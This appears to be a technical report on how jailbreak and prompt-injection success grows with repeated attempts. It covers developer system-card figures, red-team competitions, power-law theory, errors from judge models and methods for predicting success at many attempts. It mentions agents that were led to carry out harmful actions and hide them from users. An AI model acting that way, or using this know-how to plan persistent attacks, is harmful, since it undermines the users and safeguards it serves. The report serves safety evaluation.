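For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. In computer use without extra safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All of them came from one of the 14 scenarios, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. If attempts had been equally likely to succeed in every scenario, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success.

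Safeguards can also affect the two measures differently. In the coding test, Anthropic added probes, which are programs that inspect what a tool returns and flag suspected hidden instructions. For Opus 5, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18% and the number of affected scenarios from 13 to 4 out of 40. For Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of affected scenarios rose from 8 to 11. With so few scenarios, the increase may be chance, but these results give no reason to think the probes would stop a persistent attacker on that model.

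The strongest result in the same card is for browser use. Without safeguards, Opus 5 followed a hidden instruction in 11 of 129 scenarios when the attacker had ten attempts at each. With probes and a second program that blocks dangerous actions, it did so in none. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those an attacker might use, then by the rule of three, the attacker could still succeed within ten attempts in up to 2.3% of all such scenarios. More attempts could raise that figure.

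Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually can't see the system they are targeting, and repeated attempts may expose them. In the coding test, though, Shade practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it against the new ones, so the new models may look safer than they would against an attacker who had practised on them.

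### Comparing developers

The Opus 5 card also includes a Gray Swan benchmark that tests models from several developers against 1,130 attacks. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
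| Muse Spark (Meta) | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | not given | 43.9% |

OpenAI's three models rank in the opposite order in its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for hidden instructions of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. OpenAI used different attacks, so repetition may not explain the reversal. Still, a customer can't tell from an average per attempt which of the three would best resist someone who tries 15 times.

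Few developers publish attack results by number of attempts. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found them only in Anthropic's documents. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. Independent testers now fill part of the gap. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in Gray Swan's tracker, attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

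### Public competitions

Human attackers also have a low success rate per attempt but are almost certain to succeed over many attempts. The Decoder reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents between March 8 and April 6, 2025, in a competition that Gray Swan organised and the UK AI Security Institute hosted. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, about 3.4%, and every system failed at least some of the time. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou gives the rate as one violation every 25 chats.

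For most of the forbidden behaviours, participants could make nearly all the agents misbehave within 10 to 100 queries. This roughly matches the simple formula: at a constant 4% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 34% after 10 attempts and 98% after 100. The match may be partly luck, because people learn from their failures, which changes their chance of success.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a later Gray Swan competition limited to attacks that used hidden instructions. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Over three weeks, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

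Repeated attempts do not always succeed. Willison (2026) discusses an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 and instructed never to reveal its secrets in response to an email. It withstood 6,000 attempts, which by the rule of three puts the success rate of similar attacks below about 1 in 2,000. This bound is specific to one combination of model, task and attacker: Shade's first attempts on the same model in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time. Willison would still not use such a system where one successful attack could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failures do not guarantee that the next attacker will fail.

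### A hundred copies of one attempt

ASR@N describes a real attacker only if the N attempts differ. Zhang and colleagues discovered that in one of their own experiments the attempts were identical, because each used the same prompt, a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed, the setting that controls the random draws. All 100 replies to a request were real outputs, so nothing looked wrong when the researchers read them, but they were copies of a single attempt. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole set of experiments.

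Copied responses hide the effect of retrying. Each request then succeeds every time or never, so ASR@100 is no higher than ASR@1. The estimator can't detect the copying because it uses only c and M.

Zhang and colleagues recommend counting the distinct replies to each request, dividing by N, and taking the median over all requests. A value near 1 means that almost every attempt produced a new reply, and the values in their main experiments were between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value should be treated as a warning rather than an error, because a safeguard that blocks every attempt with the same standard message also produces identical replies. A high value doesn't prove that the model had a real chance of complying, because a hundred refusals in slightly different words would also pass the check.

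### Judges that err once in a thousand times

Repetition also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags one reply in a thousand. The chance of at least one false flag in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and the tester would report that as the model's ASR@1,000.

| Judge's false-positive rate | False ASR@100 | False ASR@1,000 | False ASR@10,000 |
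| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | ~100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent. If they occur mainly on a few confusing requests, fewer requests will be affected. Missed successes distort the results less. A judge that overlooks half of them halves p, which for small p has the same effect as halving the number of attempts. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where a hundredfold increase in attempts only raised the success rate from 41% to 78%, that would change the rate by a few percentage points.

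Hughes and colleagues used filters and manual review to deal with false alarms. The program ignored flagged replies that had 50 words or fewer or merely restated the request, and people checked the rest. But a false alarm that got past the filters ended its run, so when a reviewer rejected it, the request counted as a failure even if a later attempt would have worked. Hughes and colleagues think this is why success on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appeared to level off at high N. Manual review therefore kept the success rates from being too high but could leave them too low. Continuing the run after each rejected reply would fix both problems, but people would have to read more replies.

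Judges can also disagree about what counts as harmful. Zhang and colleagues compared two judges on the same replies and found success rates that differed by up to 40 percentage points, in both directions. One judge sometimes flagged a reply only because it repeated the harmful request.

Tests of agents can often avoid the problem, because a program can check whether the forbidden action took place. In its browser test for Opus 4.5, Anthropic instead used a language model as the judge, and warned that the judge might raise false alarms but would miss almost no real successes. The attacker had 100 attempts per scenario. With that many attempts, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would mark 63% of scenarios as failures even if no attack succeeded. For Opus 5, Anthropic checked the result with a program.

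## Why average attack success follows a power law

With a reliable judge and attempts that really differ, the growth of ASR@N depends on how the success probability p varies between requests. When the mean of p is 1%, ASR@100 is 63% at one extreme, where every request has p = 1%. At the other extreme, 1% of requests always succeed and the others never do, so ASR@N stays at 1% however often the attacker tries.

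Measured success rates usually fall between the two. They keep rising, but more and more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that for most models the rise roughly follows a power law:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ aN^(−b)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are positive constants that differ between models. The left side is zero when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls. At high success rates, it nearly equals the share of requests that have not yet succeeded (0.105 at 90% success). Every tenfold increase in attempts divides the left side by 10^b. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it roughly halves each time, from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.46 at 1,000 and 0.25 at 10,000.

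*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) points out that the power law is puzzling, because the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially for a single request, while the average across requests falls far more slowly. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, so every additional attempt multiplies it by the same factor. With p = 1%, the chance of no success is 37% after 100 attempts, 13% after 200 and 5% after 300.

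### How exponentials add up to a power law

Suppose half of all requests have p = 1 in 10, a quarter have p = 1 in 100, an eighth have p = 1 in 1,000, and so on, with each group ten times harder and half as large as the one before. The share of requests without a success is then:

| Attempts | Requests without a success |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 8% |

The share halves with every tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with b ≈ 0.3, even though each group shrinks exponentially. After 1,000 attempts, the two easiest groups are practically gone, the 1-in-1,000 group is down to 37% of its original size, and the harder groups have barely changed. By 10,000 attempts, the 1-in-1,000 group is gone too, and the next, smaller group is shrinking. The same pattern repeats with each further tenfold increase.

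Psychologists found the same effect when averaging over people. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes Heathcote and colleagues' analysis of 40 data sets on how people learn skills. An exponential curve fitted better than a power law for more than 80% of individuals, but averaging favoured the power law. Forgetting followed a similar pattern in the article's own experiment on the sense of balance. For individuals, the power-law fit had on average a 31% larger error than the exponential fit, but the difference was negligible when a single curve was fitted to all 921 data points.

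### What the hardest requests must look like

Schaeffer and colleagues worked out exactly when averaging produces a power law. Let f(p) be the density of p, which describes how the requests are spread over the possible values of p: the area under f between two values is the share of requests between them. The success rate is then

ASR@N = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Two theorems connect the shape of f near zero to the growth of ASR@N. In words, if the density near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the average follows a power law with exponent b. Conversely, if the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must be proportional to p^(b−1). In symbols:

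- If f(p) ≈ Cp^(b−1) for small p, then −log(ASR@N) ≈ CΓ(b)N^(−b) for large N.
- If −log(ASR@N) ≈ AN^(−b) for large N, then f(p) ≈ (A/Γ(b))p^(b−1) for small p.

C and A are positive constants, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions and is just another constant here. The converse holds under the mild conditions that the density does not oscillate wildly near zero and that no group of requests has p exactly zero.

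In the proof of the first theorem, N is large, so (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), which is tiny unless p is around 1/N or smaller. Only the density near zero matters, so we can replace f(p) with Cp^(b−1). Substituting u = Np then takes a factor of N^(−b) out of the integral and leaves C∫u^(b−1)e^(−u)du, which is CΓ(b). The integral is a continuous version of the groups in the table, with p^(b−1) setting the size of each group.

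The exponent b therefore describes how quickly requests become scarcer as they get harder. Integrating the density shows that the share of requests with p below some small value x is proportional to x^b. If b is 0.3, about half as many requests have p below 1 in 10,000 as below 1 in 1,000, but if b is 1, only a tenth as many do. By the theorem, when N is large and b is between 0 and 1, the share of requests without a success after N attempts is 89 to 100% of the share with p below 1/N.

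Many simple distributions meet the condition. For example, any continuous density that is positive at p = 0 gives b = 1. But if p has a minimum above zero, the share of requests without a success eventually falls exponentially. This applies to any fixed list of requests that can all succeed, because the lowest p on the list is above zero. The success rate on a list of 159 requests can therefore follow a power law only over a limited range of N. The theorems describe the larger population of requests from which the list is drawn.

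### Evidence from mathematics and jailbreaks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on two sets of data. In the first, Brown and colleagues gave seven Pythia models (small open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters) 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 competition problems from the MATH collection. In the second, Hughes and colleagues attacked several models with 159 HarmBench requests. In both, −log of the success rate fell exponentially for each problem or request as attempts increased, while −log of the average success rate followed a power law for every model but one.

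They also estimated p for each problem and request. For the models that followed a power law, these estimates were fitted well by a density that behaves like a power of p near zero. The highest values of p were often only around 1% or 10%, so even the easiest requests usually failed on a single attempt.

The evidence from the mathematics problems is stronger than the evidence from the attacks. Attacks on each request stopped after the first success, so the data show roughly when that success came but little about the shape of the request's curve. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the attack attempts were not fully independent, but they consider the effect on their results minor.

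The table gives their fitted constants for text attacks and the success rates the curves imply. Their own table lists "Claude 3.5 Opus", which is probably Claude 3 Opus, the model Hughes and colleagues tested.

| Model | a | b | Fitted ASR@1 | Fitted ASR@10,000 | Increase in attempts that halves −log(ASR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.296 | 0.256 | 0.2% | 55% | 15-fold |
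| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.158 | 0.303 | 0.2% | 69% | 10-fold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.436 | 0.312 | 3.2% | 82% | 9-fold |
| GPT-4o | 3.639 | 0.395 | 2.6% | 91% | 6-fold |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.630 | 0.448 | 7.2% | 96% | 5-fold |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.637 | 0.492 | 2.6% | 96% | 4-fold |

At 10,000 attempts, the fitted curves are two to five percentage points above the rates that Hughes and colleagues reported for the same models, so the power law fits well but not exactly.

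GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini have practically the same a, so their fitted success rates are both 2.6% after one attempt. After 100 attempts, the rates rise to 55% for GPT-4o and 69% for GPT-4o Mini. The whole difference comes from b, which reflects that hard requests are rarer for the smaller model.

On the mathematics problems, b rose steadily with model size, from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.370 for the largest. Success here means a correct answer, so a higher b is better. Halving −log of the success rate takes about 6.5 times as many attempts for the largest model and 36 times as many for the smallest.

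Programming problems show a similar pattern. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 100 attempts at each of 164 Python problems. They estimated b from the overall success curve and again from how many of the remaining problems the model solved in each round, and got 0.34 both times.

Correlated attempts could also explain the slow rise. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) showed that a spread in p reproduces the success curves of several language models, but so does a model in which every problem is equally hard and the attempts are correlated. Each correlated attempt adds less than the one before because it partly repeats earlier ones. Both explanations fit the average curve, but the curves for individual problems can help distinguish them. Correlated attempts would slow progress on each problem too,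 whereas Schaeffer and colleagues found the exponential curves that independent attempts should produce.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why so many collections of problems have the density of success rates near zero that a power law requires. People who build benchmarks deliberately include a range of difficulties, and researchers pay more attention to data with a striking pattern. If so, the exponent b depends on the choice of requests as well as on the model, and an attacker with a different list of requests could see a different value.

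### Why Llama 3 8B was the exception

The success rate on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded within the 10,000 attempts allowed, so there were none of the very hard requests that slow the average for other models. For example, if every request had a p of at least 1 in 500, a given request would have at most about a 1 in 22,000 chance of failing on all of its first 5,000 attempts.

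*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) extends the theorem to cases where p has no strict minimum but its density vanishes exponentially fast as p approaches zero. Very hard requests then exist, but they are so rare that the share of requests without a success falls faster than any power of N.

The claim that every request succeeded differs slightly from the 94% success rate that Hughes and colleagues reported for a small Llama model, presumably the same one. Schaeffer and colleagues may have counted some flagged replies as successes that Hughes and colleagues would have rejected in manual review. If so, some requests that seemed easy may have produced only false alarms, and the true curve could be closer to a power law than it looks.

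### A worked example

The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how p varies. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). When p is near zero, the factor (1 − p)^(β−1) is almost 1, so the exponent b of the power law is α. Levi's fits to mathematics and programming problems had α around 0.35 and β between 2 and 20. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the mean is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%.

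If all requests had this p, 100 attempts would succeed on 99.99% of them. With the Beta distribution, the exact success rate is

ASR@N = 1 − Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N))

which gives 74% at 100 attempts, 89% at 1,000 and 96% at 10,000. The next table compares this with two other Beta distributions that have the same mean.

| Distribution of p | b | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
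| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All requests equal | no power law | 9.1% | 99.99% | ~100% | ~100% |
| Beta(1, 10) | 1 | 9.1% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Beta(0.4, 4) | 0.4 | 9.1% | 74% | 89% | 96% |
| Beta(0.2, 2) | 0.2 | 9.1% | 56% | 72% | 83% |

A tester who tried each request once could not tell these four cases apart. After 1,000 attempts at each request, the share of requests that have never succeeded ranges from practically zero to 28%.

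The slowdown comes from the easy requests dropping out. Meir and colleagues show that if p initially follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, then among requests that have failed n times it follows a Beta(α, β + n) distribution. The next attempt on those requests succeeds with an average probability of α/(α + β + n). For Beta(0.4, 4), this is 9.1% on the first attempt, 0.38% after 100 failures, 0.04% after 1,000 and 0.004% after 10,000. Each request stays as hard as it was, but each failure makes it more likely that the request was hard from the start.

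### The average says little about persistent attackers

Once N is large, easy requests no longer affect the growth of ASR@N. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models (2025)* compares an easy problem with a 25% chance of success per attempt to a very easy one with a 75% chance. Telling them apart barely helps predict success after many attempts, because even the 25% problem has a 99.7% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail (2026)* reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified mathematical model, where the long-run exponent depends only on how common the hardest cases are.

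A developer can therefore greatly reduce the average success rate while barely affecting a persistent attacker. Suppose a new safeguard halves p for every request in the Beta(0.4, 4) example. The average success rate per attempt falls from 9.1% to 4.5%, but ASR@1,000 falls only from 89% to 86%, because halving a small p has nearly the same effect as halving the number of attempts. If the safeguard works only on the easy requests, the average may fall even further while ASR@1,000 stays the same. To substantially reduce successes after many attempts, a safeguard has to make many more requests extremely hard or impossible.

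The average number of attempts per success can also mislead. All the exponents fitted to the attack data are below 1, and Meir and colleagues show that the average number of attempts needed for a randomly chosen request is then infinite. Every request with a p above zero eventually succeeds, but the hardest ones take so many attempts that they make the average infinite. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, half of all requests still succeed within about 20 attempts.

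This applies to someone who keeps trying one request until it succeeds. Meir and colleagues prove that an attacker who wants as many successes as possible from a long list of requests does best by trying each one once before retrying any. If the list is long enough, the attacker in the example then needs an average of about 11 attempts per success, or one divided by the mean p. The average success rate per attempt is therefore a useful measure of the risk from an attacker who will take any success, but it can be badly misleading for one who needs a particular answer.

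The average also isn't enough to tell whether the success rate has a ceiling below 100%. If a tenth of requests have p exactly zero, ASR@N can never exceed 90%, and −log(ASR@N) levels off at about 0.105 instead of continuing to fall. Levi includes such a maximum in his formula. But in a test of 10,000 attempts, a request that never succeeds looks the same as one that succeeds once in ten million, which sets no ceiling. Adding more requests doesn't solve this. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify (2026)* points out that a fixed number of attempts per problem can't fully determine the distribution of p, however many problems there are.

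## Predicting success after many attempts from a few

Making 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests produces about 1.6 million outputs, and a judge has to check every one. Most testers have the budget for far fewer, so they make n attempts at each request and try to predict ASR@N from the results, where N is larger than n.

### Why observed rates are not enough

The obvious method, dividing each request's successes by n and using the result as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives a request that has not succeeded yet no chance of success, however large N is. A request with a true p of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing all of its first 100 attempts, which makes the prediction zero, although it would succeed within 1,000 attempts 99% of the time. If it succeeds once in those 100 attempts, the observed rate is 1% and the prediction for 1,000 attempts is practically 100%. Over many such tests, the average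 prediction is about 39%.

When N is at least ten times n, a single observed success brings a request's prediction close to 100%, and no successes leave it at zero. The prediction for a whole list of requests at 1,000 attempts each is therefore almost exactly the ASR@100 that the tester has already measured.

### Extending a straight line

Hughes and colleagues worked with the average curve instead. If −log(ASR@N) follows a power law, taking logarithms once more gives a straight line:

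log(−log(ASR@N)) ≈ log a − b log N

A line fitted to the first 1,000 text attempts and extended to 10,000 differed from the measured success rates by 4.4 percentage points on average.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) fell from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.46 at 1,000. Another fall by the same factor gives 0.24 at 10,000, or a success rate of 79%, and the measured rate was 78%. The same calculation for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and the two Gemini 1.5 models also comes within two percentage points of the measured rate. These matches aren't a fair test of forecasting, though, because Hughes and colleagues derived the figures for 100 and 1,000 attempts from runs of up to 10,000.

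Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object to fitting such lines. Ordinary regression assumes that the points are independent, but every point on the curve comes from the same record of attempts. The points also differ in reliability. For a single request with p = 0.5% and 100 recorded attempts, the standard error of the estimated success rate is 0.7 percentage points at N = 1 and 49 points at N = 100.

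A line can also fit the early attempts well and still have the wrong slope for later ones. Suppose the share of requests without a success after N attempts is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.1. The second term becomes the larger one after about a dozen attempts. A power law through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.08% of requests will still have no success after 10,000 attempts, but the true share is 4%.

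In tests by Kazdan and colleagues, regression often predicted success rates above 100%. This result is weaker evidence against the method Hughes and colleagues used, because their formula always gives a rate below 100%. The regression printed in the Kazdan paper fits a line to −log(ASR@N) itself, and that line can fall below zero, which implies a rate above 100%.

### Estimating how p varies

A tester can also estimate how p varies between requests and calculate the curve from that. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted requests into bins by their observed success rates, with a separate bin for those that never succeeded. A request in that bin could have any p below roughly 1/n, which is too small for the test to measure. They then found the distribution of p that best matched the number of requests in each bin. On synthetic data with a known exponent b, this method's relative error in b was about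 a tenth of that from fitting a line. They did not use the method to predict success rates beyond the measured attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the binned method, extended it to make such predictions and found that the predictions were consistently too low for large N. To see why, they simulated 100 attempts at each of 10,000 problems whose success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The binned fit put far too many problems near zero.

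They replaced the bins with a Beta-binomial model. It assumes that each request's p comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution and that its attempts are independent. The probability of seeing c successes in n attempts at a randomly chosen request is then

P(c) = C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the area under a Beta density equal 1. A program searches for the α and β that make the recorded counts most probable.

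For a request without any successes, the formula gives the average probability of n failures in a row, so the request counts as evidence that p is low but not necessarily zero. If α = 0.4 and β = 4, for example, about 60% of the requests that fail 100 times would succeed at least once in the next 900 attempts. Using their observed success rate of zero as p would predict no successes.

Kazdan and colleagues also divide the attempts unevenly. Their program always tries the request with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. After an easy request succeeds once, it gets no more attempts until every other request has succeeded too. For a simpler estimator, they prove that the best number of attempts at a request is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2N − 1), where p is the request's chance of success per attempt and N is the number of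 attempts in the prediction. This is largest at p = 1/(2N), so requests that succeed about once in 2,000 attempts are the most useful for predicting ASR@1,000.

The sampling rule would waste attempts on a request that can never succeed, because it would always be among those with the fewest successes. The paper assumes no such requests exist. On recorded attempts at mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, the combined method gave the most accurate predictions of any method tested. The researchers could separate the benefit of uneven sampling from that of the better fit only on synthetic data, where uneven sampling helped most when a few problems were much harder than the rest.

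### SABER

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the Beta-binomial model to jailbreaks in a method they call SABER. It usually makes the same number of attempts at every request. With a Beta distribution, the share of requests without a success after many attempts is roughly a constant times N^(−α). The same is true at n, with the same constant, so dividing one expression by the other removes it:

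ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α

The tester measures ASR@n directly and needs the fitted model only for α. Suppose 77% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.33. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the remaining 23% by 0.1^0.33, or about 0.47. That leaves 11% of requests unsuccessful, so the predicted success rate is 89%. Starting from a measured value limits the error if the Beta distribution fits imperfectly.

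Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. One attack makes random changes to the text, like those of Hughes and colleagues, and the other two, ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1, are language models trained to write attacks. The table shows predictions of ASR@1,000 for GPT-4.1-mini, based on 100 attempts per request. The last column gives the approximate α that the two sets of predictions imply.

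| Attack | Judge | Observed rates plugged in | SABER | Measured | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADV-LLM | HarmBench classifier | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% | 0.15 |
| ADV-LLM | LLM classifier | 58.9% | 70.0% | 72.2% | 0.14 |
| Random text changes | HarmBench classifier | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% | 0.33 |
| Random text changes | LLM classifier | 67.0% | 82.5% | 88.6% | 0.28 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | HarmBench classifier | 97.5% | 99.7% | ~100% | 0.94 |
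| Jailbreak-R1 | LLM classifier | 90.3% | 97.9% | 98.4% | 0.67 |

Over all twelve combinations, including those for a small Llama model, the average error was 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for plugging in observed rates. On a list of 159 requests, those errors equal about 3 and 19 requests, respectively. Other parts of the paper give slightly different averages for the same test, but the gap is always large. SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the twelve cases and too high in two, so a developer relying on them would usually have underestimated the risk a little.

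Testing more requests can help more than making more attempts at each one. When Feng and colleagues simulated 159 requests whose p followed a Beta distribution, 50 attempts per request gave nearly as good an estimate of α as 1,000. In the real data, cutting the list from 159 requests to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 points to 2.9. The fitted α may also change if the requests, attack, model or judge change.

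The formula can be turned around to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs for a target success rate:

N ≈ n × ((1 − ASR@n)/(1 − target))^(1/α)

If half of the requests succeed within 100 attempts, reaching 95% takes about 1,000 attempts when α is 1, 10,000 when it is 0.5, and a million when it is 0.25. Risk therefore grows slowly when α is small, though the paper's explanation of the formula wrongly states that it grows rapidly. In three tests with 200 attempts per request, the formula's estimates of the attempts needed for 95% were off by 4%, 12% and 19%. The true numbers were all below 500, so these tests involved little extrapolation.

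### When a weaker attack overtakes a stronger one

Because α differs between attacks, the attack that works best on the first attempt may not be the most dangerous after many. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random text changes succeeded less often than ADV-LLM after one attempt but more often after 15. After 1,000 attempts, they were ahead by 17 points according to one judge and 16 according to the other.

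This can happen when one attack works very well on a few requests and another works occasionally on most of them. Suppose the first always succeeds on 30% of requests and never on the rest, while the second has a 5% chance on every request. The first attack's success rate stays at 30% however many attempts are made. The second's rises from 5% after one attempt to about 30% after seven and 54% after 15.

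The judge can also affect the order of the attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates may differ between attacks. If the judge wrongly flags more of one attack's harmless replies, that attack will seem to improve faster than it does. Here both judges ranked the attacks in the same order at 1,000 attempts, so errors specific to one judge probably don't explain the reversal.

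Rankings of models or safeguards can reverse in the same way, and making ten or twenty attempts at each request would often reveal the reversal with little extra effort. For the Jailbreak-R1 attack on GPT-4.1-mini, SABER used ten attempts per request to predict the attack success rate after 50 attempts (ASR@50). Its error was 0.25 points, compared with 22.73 points when the observed rates were plugged in directly.

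### Whether the power law lasts

SABER assumes that the exponent stays the same as N grows. The exponent depends on how common requests with a very low p are, and those are the requests that a small test measures worst.

On any finite list of requests that can all succeed, the power law eventually gives way to exponential decay, because the hardest request comes to account for nearly all of the share without a success. Suppose the two hardest requests have p = 0.1% and p = 0.2%. After 5,000 attempts, their chances of never having succeeded are 0.67% and 0.0045%, so the hardest request contributes about 150 times as much to that share as the next hardest. From then on, the share is approximately the hardest request's (1 − p)^N divided by the number of requests on the list.

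Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report such a change in experiments. They describe it with the formula

1 − ASR@N ≈ CN^(−ν)e^(−μN)

where C, ν and μ are constants. If μ is zero, this is a power law with exponent ν. If μ is 0.001, the exponential factor is still 0.9 at 100 attempts but falls to 0.37 at 1,000 and to less than one in 20,000 at 10,000.

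In Halder and colleagues' theory, μ is above zero when even the safest request has some minimum chance of failing on each attempt. They argue that a strong attack can create such a minimum. Under a strong attack on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, even the safest requests got a safe reply only about 90% of the time. At that rate, the chance of getting safe replies on all 100 of 100 attempts is about 0.003%. The curve for this model bent away from a straight line, while the curve for a closed OpenAI model, which the paper names inconsistently, stayed nearly straight. Other open models showed similar bends, but Halder and colleagues describe the match with their theory as qualitative.

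Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponential phase comes from the limited number of requests in the test, not from a change in how attacks work. When Biroli drew random subsets from a list of 400 requests, the curve for each subset followed the same path until its hardest request dominated the curve. Larger subsets left that path later. If p had a true minimum, the point of departure would stop moving once the list was long enough, but 400 requests may be too few to show this. Biroli also used random alterations instead of the stronger attacks that Halder and colleagues studied, so both could be right about their own experiments.

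Biroli also objects that the exponent was never fixed. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the exponent for the share of requests without a success rose steadily from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. With a stricter judge, it rose from 0.13 to 0.65. No single request made up more than half of the remaining share in this range, so the hardest request alone cannot explain the rise.

Biroli explains it with a model in which log p roughly follows a normal distribution across requests. Very hard requests then become scarce faster than under any power law, and the exponent keeps rising slowly with N. If that is correct, a prediction with a fixed exponent will overestimate the number of requests without a success. This would fit the SABER results, most of which were slightly too low.

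### From 100 attempts to 10,000

Biroli fitted the model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested its long-range predictions on two of them, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. The fit used 100 random alterations of each request, and the test used 10,000 new ones. The table shows the factor by which the predicted share of requests with no success typically differed from the measured share.

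| Model | Biroli's model | Beta fit, as in SABER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Predictions from a straight-line power law were off by factors of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and judge. On the 7-billion-parameter model, they were about as accurate as the Beta fit's. Biroli's model also predicted results for requests it had not been fitted to, and under the stricter judges it did so more accurately than the Beta fit.

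The forecast, however, used three times as many replies as the 10,000-attempt run it predicted. Biroli sampled 300 replies for each of the 100 alterations, or 30,000 per request. The result supports the proposed shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that a tester limited to 100 replies per request could predict the success rate after 10,000 attempts equally well.

The judge's errors are another problem. In a blind human check of 500 replies from the 3-billion-parameter model, weighted for how common each kind of reply was, only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. On the 20 hardest requests, people found harm in just two of 97 replies that only the main judge had flagged. The main judge's false-positive rate on those requests was about 1.4%, so a request that never succeeds would still have a 94% chance of being flagged at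 least once in 200 attempts.

These false alarms change where the exponential phase begins. With the main judge, the hardest request began to dominate after about 110 attempts. With the stricter judge, this had not happened by 10,000 attempts, and Biroli's model predicts it at about 20,000. A judge that occasionally raises false alarms on every request gives each one a minimum apparent p, which would produce an exponential phase even if some requests were impossible. Halder and colleagues used a single 7-billion-parameter model as the judge in their main experiments, so false alarms could also have contributed to the bends they saw.

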